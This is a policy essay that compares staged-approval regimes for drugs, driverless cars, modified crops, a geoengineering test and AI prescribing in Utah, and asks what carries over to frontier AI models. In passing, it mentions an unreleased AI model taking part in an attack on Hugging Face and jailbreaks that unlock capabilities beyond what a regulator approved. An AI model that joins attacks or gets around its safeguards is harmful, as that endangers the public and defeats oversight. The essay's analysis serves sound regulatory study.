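Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that the two parts of approval regulation, required tests and a licence that depends on them, strengthen each other. A drug company runs the required tests because it can't sell the drug without the results, and it tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers. It also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since most of its future profit will come from drugs the regulator hasn't approved yet. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months should have at least as strong a reason to keep that trust.

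Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that make the system work for drugs, and find that frontier AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can say what the product is | A registered molecule | A model that its developer or customers can alter with more training or new tools |
| It knows which companies to regulate | One sponsor answers for each application | The leading developers are well known, but others may modify or deploy their models |
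| Tests measure the important harms | Decades of data on liver damage, heart damage and so on | Some harms have no agreed probability, and nobody has thought of others |
| It can see the testing | Registered trials in hospitals | Private tests, some of which the developer may not even document |
| It can see development and sale | Insurers, pharmacies and police make secret sales difficult | Huge training runs are noticeable, but smaller or foreign ones may not be |

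Evidence from trials is harder to pool for an AI model than for a drug because the model isn't a fixed product. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Two companies using Fable 5 with different tools and permissions aren't repeating the same experiment in that sense, and neither are two versions of Fable with different classifiers.

A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but someone can steal an unreleased AI model or misuse it inside the company that built it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs or for running the data centres that hold such models. They wrote this two years before an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

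Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators use to see whether a bank would survive a crisis. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a large enough fall in house prices. Anthropic's June audit of Mythos 5 had a similar gap. But Carpenter and Ezell don't think a regulator should choose the strictest rule whenever somebody can imagine a terrible outcome. They think it should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

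Regulators also need enough staff to check what companies tell them. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to the paper, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

The paper concludes that, as of 2024, the conditions for effective approval regulation may not yet exist. The main obstacles it names are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but it says this does not show that approval is impossible. It suggests treating existing rules as experiments rather than designing a particular trial. Governments could start with registration, reporting and incident databases, see which definitions and tests work, and build stricter rules on those. Different countries could try different versions, though their rules would then be less consistent.

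American drug law developed in stages. From 1906 the federal government could remove bad drugs from the market, but it began reviewing most drugs before sale only in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Europe long had weaker drug regulation than the United States, but this did not weaken American rules, and Europe moved towards the American standard.

A disaster prompted each change in the law. The 1938 law followed more than 100 deaths from a poisonous liquid medicine, and the 1962 law followed thousands of birth defects from thalidomide, mostly outside the United States. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by experience works badly if the first incident is a catastrophe. Their approach therefore seems better suited to cyberattacks, which vary in scale and give some warning, than to engineered epidemics. It also requires the regulator to learn of incidents,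 and the Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold.

### Driverless cars in California

In California, a company needs approval from two agencies before it can sell driverless taxi rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

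Under the rules that applied in 2023, the company ran and paid for its own tests and certified that its cars could drive safely under stated conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The DMV could refuse an application or add restrictions, but it set no maximum crash rate. Companies had to report collisions within ten days. Companies testing with safety drivers also had to report each year how often the drivers took over.

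In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day but didn't show them the footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had played them the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The commission also suspended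 Cruise's permit.

The DMV moved Cruise back to an earlier stage, testing with a safety driver, without shutting it down. The suspension of Fable 5 had no such intermediate option. The DMV also acted under rules it had published in advance and gave its reasons the same day, and AI regulators could easily do both. But the episode showed how much a regulator relies on the company's own recordings. Those recordings could be compared with what witnesses on the street remembered, which is much harder to do with an AI developer's logs.

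The permits could not have rested on proof that the cars killed fewer people than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive to show this. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the required distance without a death is

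3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 driverless cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for about 12.5 years to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Showing that they were 20% better would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without anyone at the wheel, less than 2% of Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million. In 2025 the DMV proposed that companies drive at least 50,000 test miles at each stage before moving an ordinary car to the next one. The target is 5,500 times that distance. Driving 50,000 miles can reveal that a car routinely drives badly, but it gives a regulator almost no evidence about deaths.

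Less serious events happen more often, so their rates can be measured over fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on injuries, and about 1.6 million without a reported crash would show the same for crashes. Regulators can use injury and crash rates as an early sign of how dangerous a car is, as long as minor and deadly crashes have similar causes. But dragging someone after a collision has little in common with scraping a parked car, so regulators couldn't have predicted it from a low rate of scrapes.

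Most of the remaining evidence has to come from public use. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, nearly two years after the commission's vote. Learning this way is defensible for cars because one bad crash hurts a few people and the company can then take the fleet off the road. It is also defensible for many AI failures, such as wrong answers or deleted files, but not for a failure that could kill thousands of people at once.

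A trial can bring an AI developer plenty of requests but few from attackers, which is almost the opposite of the shortage a car company faces.

### The step-by-step principle for modified crops

European Union law sets out a "step by step" principle for releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, in Directive 2001/18/EC. Developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one can go ahead. A crop might move from a laboratory to a greenhouse, a small isolated plot, larger fields and finally farmers. The directive also expects field tests in the ecosystems that the crop could affect before anyone considers selling it.

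To run a field trial of a modified crop in the European Union, the applicant pays for a risk assessment and sends it to the national authority where the trial will take place. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for more information, and the applicant can't plant anything without written consent. Before the crop can be sold, one national authority assesses it and the others can object. If they can't agree, the European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion and the decision moves to the European level. Consent to sell lasts up to ten years, and the company must monitor the crop's effects under a plan included in its application.

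Britain's farm-scale trials between 1999 and 2003 show what a larger trial can add. The government paid for researchers to grow modified crops beside conventional ones on dozens of working farms, where farmers could spray the modified crops with powerful weedkillers that would have killed ordinary varieties. Fields of modified beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer of some insects than conventional fields, while fields of modified maize had more. The differences came from how farmers used weedkiller, not from the plants themselves, so a greenhouse test of a few plants would have missed them. In 2004 the government accepted the maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed growing the beet and rape as they had been grown in the trials.

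The developer of a frontier model would similarly make each stage of a trial resemble the next in whatever is about to change. Before adding anonymous users, for example, it would test the classifiers those users will face. Two more months with Glasswing's partners would not test that change, just as growing the beet in a bigger greenhouse would not test it in a field.

The principle doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough, so politics can affect the decision. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied for approval to grow a modified maize called 1507 in Europe. European food safety scientists assessed it favourably in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act on the application. The next year 19 of 28 governments opposed the crop, too few under the voting rules to reject it, but the Commission still didn't authorise it. A developer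 in that position can't find out what else to test, because a lack of evidence is no longer what prevents approval.

### The SPICE balloon

British researchers applied a similar idea to an experiment whose physical risk was tiny. The SPICE project studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 2011 its engineers wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield, pump water up a hose and spray it into the air. The public research councils funding the project required an independent panel to review the test before it could go ahead.

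Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described the review in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* in 2013. The panel asked whether the team had:

- identified the risks and made them acceptable
- complied with the relevant regulations
- explained the project's purpose clearly
- described its possible later uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them
- found ways to understand what the public and other interested groups thought

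The panel was satisfied on the first two points and wanted more work on the other three. The research councils postponed the test. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

Spraying water over Norfolk would have harmed nobody. The panel's doubts were about what the test would lead to, which none of the other regimes here examines so directly. A similar review could be useful for AI, since a limited trial may be safe in itself and still create customers, income and expectations that make general release hard to refuse. But the review helped delay a harmless experiment that might have taught people something, and a panel free to consider any distant consequence can always find a reason to wait. Such a panel would be easier to defend if it had a deadline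 and only advised, leaving the decision to someone accountable for it.

### AI prescribing in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system picks from a fixed list of treatments that go on the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, doctors' supervision loosens in stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's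 *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one doctor in the first stage and describes the later samples as weekly.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. No frontier developer's policy sets requirements this explicit for moving a model to the next stage.

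Suppose the doctors find no errors at all. The 3/n bound then gives

- after 100 patients: 3 ÷ 100, or an error rate of up to 3%
- after 500 patients: 3 ÷ 500, or an error rate of up to 0.6%

At 3%, the system would make about 12 mistakes among the next 400 patients, who get their prescriptions before any doctor checks them. At 0.6%, it would make 60 among the next 10,000. The 0.6% bound also holds only if Nolla doesn't change the system after the first stage. If it does, only the 400 later patients count, and the bound rises to 0.75%.

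The requirement allows some errors. With 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the company's initial target was slightly below its own earlier result.

The rule on serious adverse events is very easy to pass, although it sounds stricter. If a treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 10,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients. Sampling adds little. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them contained a dangerous mistake that caused no obvious side effect, a 10% sample would take ten months, on average, to find the first such mistake, and the pilot lasts only twelve months.

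I think the design is still reasonable, because the wrong acne cream is unlikely to do serious harm. The short list of treatments contributes more to safety than the statistics do.

The company also has a tie to the people who judge it, since its chief medical adviser belongs to the team of doctors overseeing the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring, but allows it to share data with auditors vetted by the state. It also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm, and states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology. The state's AI office can grant such an agreement only with the agency that regulates the industry, according to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this case, that agency is the division that licenses professionals.

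An older Utah pilot has stayed in its first stage for longer. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. Counting a second doctor's approvals raised the figure to 97%, but the second doctor saw only cases the first had not approved, so the figure could not fall. A fairer check would also have sent the second doctor some of the approved cases.

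The doctors also thought 31% of the system's refusals on clinical grounds were too cautious, and Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more. But the adjusted system would be a different product, and the 91% figure would no longer apply to it. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot was still in its first stage in November, with a practitioner authorising every request.

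Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of objection. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended, but the state kept it going and later set up a joint working group. Nolla consulted the board before launch. The federal position is less clear. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system needs FDA review as a medical device. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's case.

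Neither pilot has a final approval step that leads to ordinary sale. Nolla's ends on 5 October 2027 unless the parties extend it. A draft state law from 24 November would keep such systems under temporary agreements. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft would count a doctor's review as meaningful only if it covered the specific output before it reached the patient, so checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count. Under that definition, Nolla's system would have no meaningful review after its 100th patient, however well it had performed. The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls such a system, including its developer, for malpractice.

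### What carries over to general-purpose models

| Regime | Who opens the gates | What evidence opens them | Who runs and pays for the tests | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, United States | The FDA, with an ethics board for trials and advice from outside experts | Animal tests before human trials; then proof of safety and benefit for a stated use | The company pays and hires the investigators; the FDA checks the data | Side-effect reports, further studies, label changes, withdrawal |
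| Driverless taxis, California in 2023 | The DMV for road use; the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | The company's test record and its certification that the cars are safe in stated conditions | The company | Collision reports; either agency can suspend its permit |
| Modified crops, EU | A national authority for field trials; national and EU bodies for sale | A risk assessment, and earlier steps that support the next one | Usually the applicant; governments sometimes pay for larger studies | Monitoring, and renewal after at most ten years |
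| SPICE balloon test, Britain | The research councils, advised by an independent panel | Acceptable risk, legal compliance, and attention to later uses and public views | The project team, with public money | The test never took place |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions, Utah | The state's AI office and its licensing division | 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events | The company; the state can use outside auditors | Sampled reviews until the agreement ends |

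Several of these features don't depend on the product and would work for an AI model that nobody fully understands. A regulator can require separate permission for a trial and for general release, publish the conditions for each, and send a developer back one stage when something goes wrong. It can ask outside experts to advise in public and insist on seeing the underlying data. It can also require each stage to test whatever the next stage will change.

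Other features of staged approval need a fixed product with a defined use. The FDA can weigh a drug's benefit against its harm because the company has named the disease it is meant to treat. An AI model might tutor a child, design a protein and search for software flaws, and no single trial could measure that balance for every use. Doctors and insurers can also refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that they think the FDA shouldn't have approved, but nobody plays that role when a person opens a chatbot. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* calls such checks a second line of defence and finds the equivalent for AI much less developed.

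AI Now's experts thought that the way financial regulators treat systemic risk might be a better guide for general-purpose models. They thought approval suits finished applications, and Nolla's system supports that view. The system can only choose from a short list, whatever network it runs on, so doctors can judge whether each choice was right.

Frontier developers already release some abilities separately, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities. A regulator could likewise approve exploit-writing, for example, only for vetted defenders. Each decision would then cover a narrower use, with results that are easier to measure. But these limits would depend on the model's safeguards, because a jailbreak can give a user abilities that the regulator never approved for release. Drug approval differs in this respect, since a doctor who prescribes an acne cream for another condition is still prescribing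 the same drug.

Frequent changes are a more manageable problem. An approval of Fable 5 at its June launch would have been out of date by July, when its classifier changed. The FDA already handles this for medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A frontier developer could probably write such a plan for a stricter classifier, but it would struggle to write one for a newly trained network because it doesn't know beforehand what the network will be able to do.
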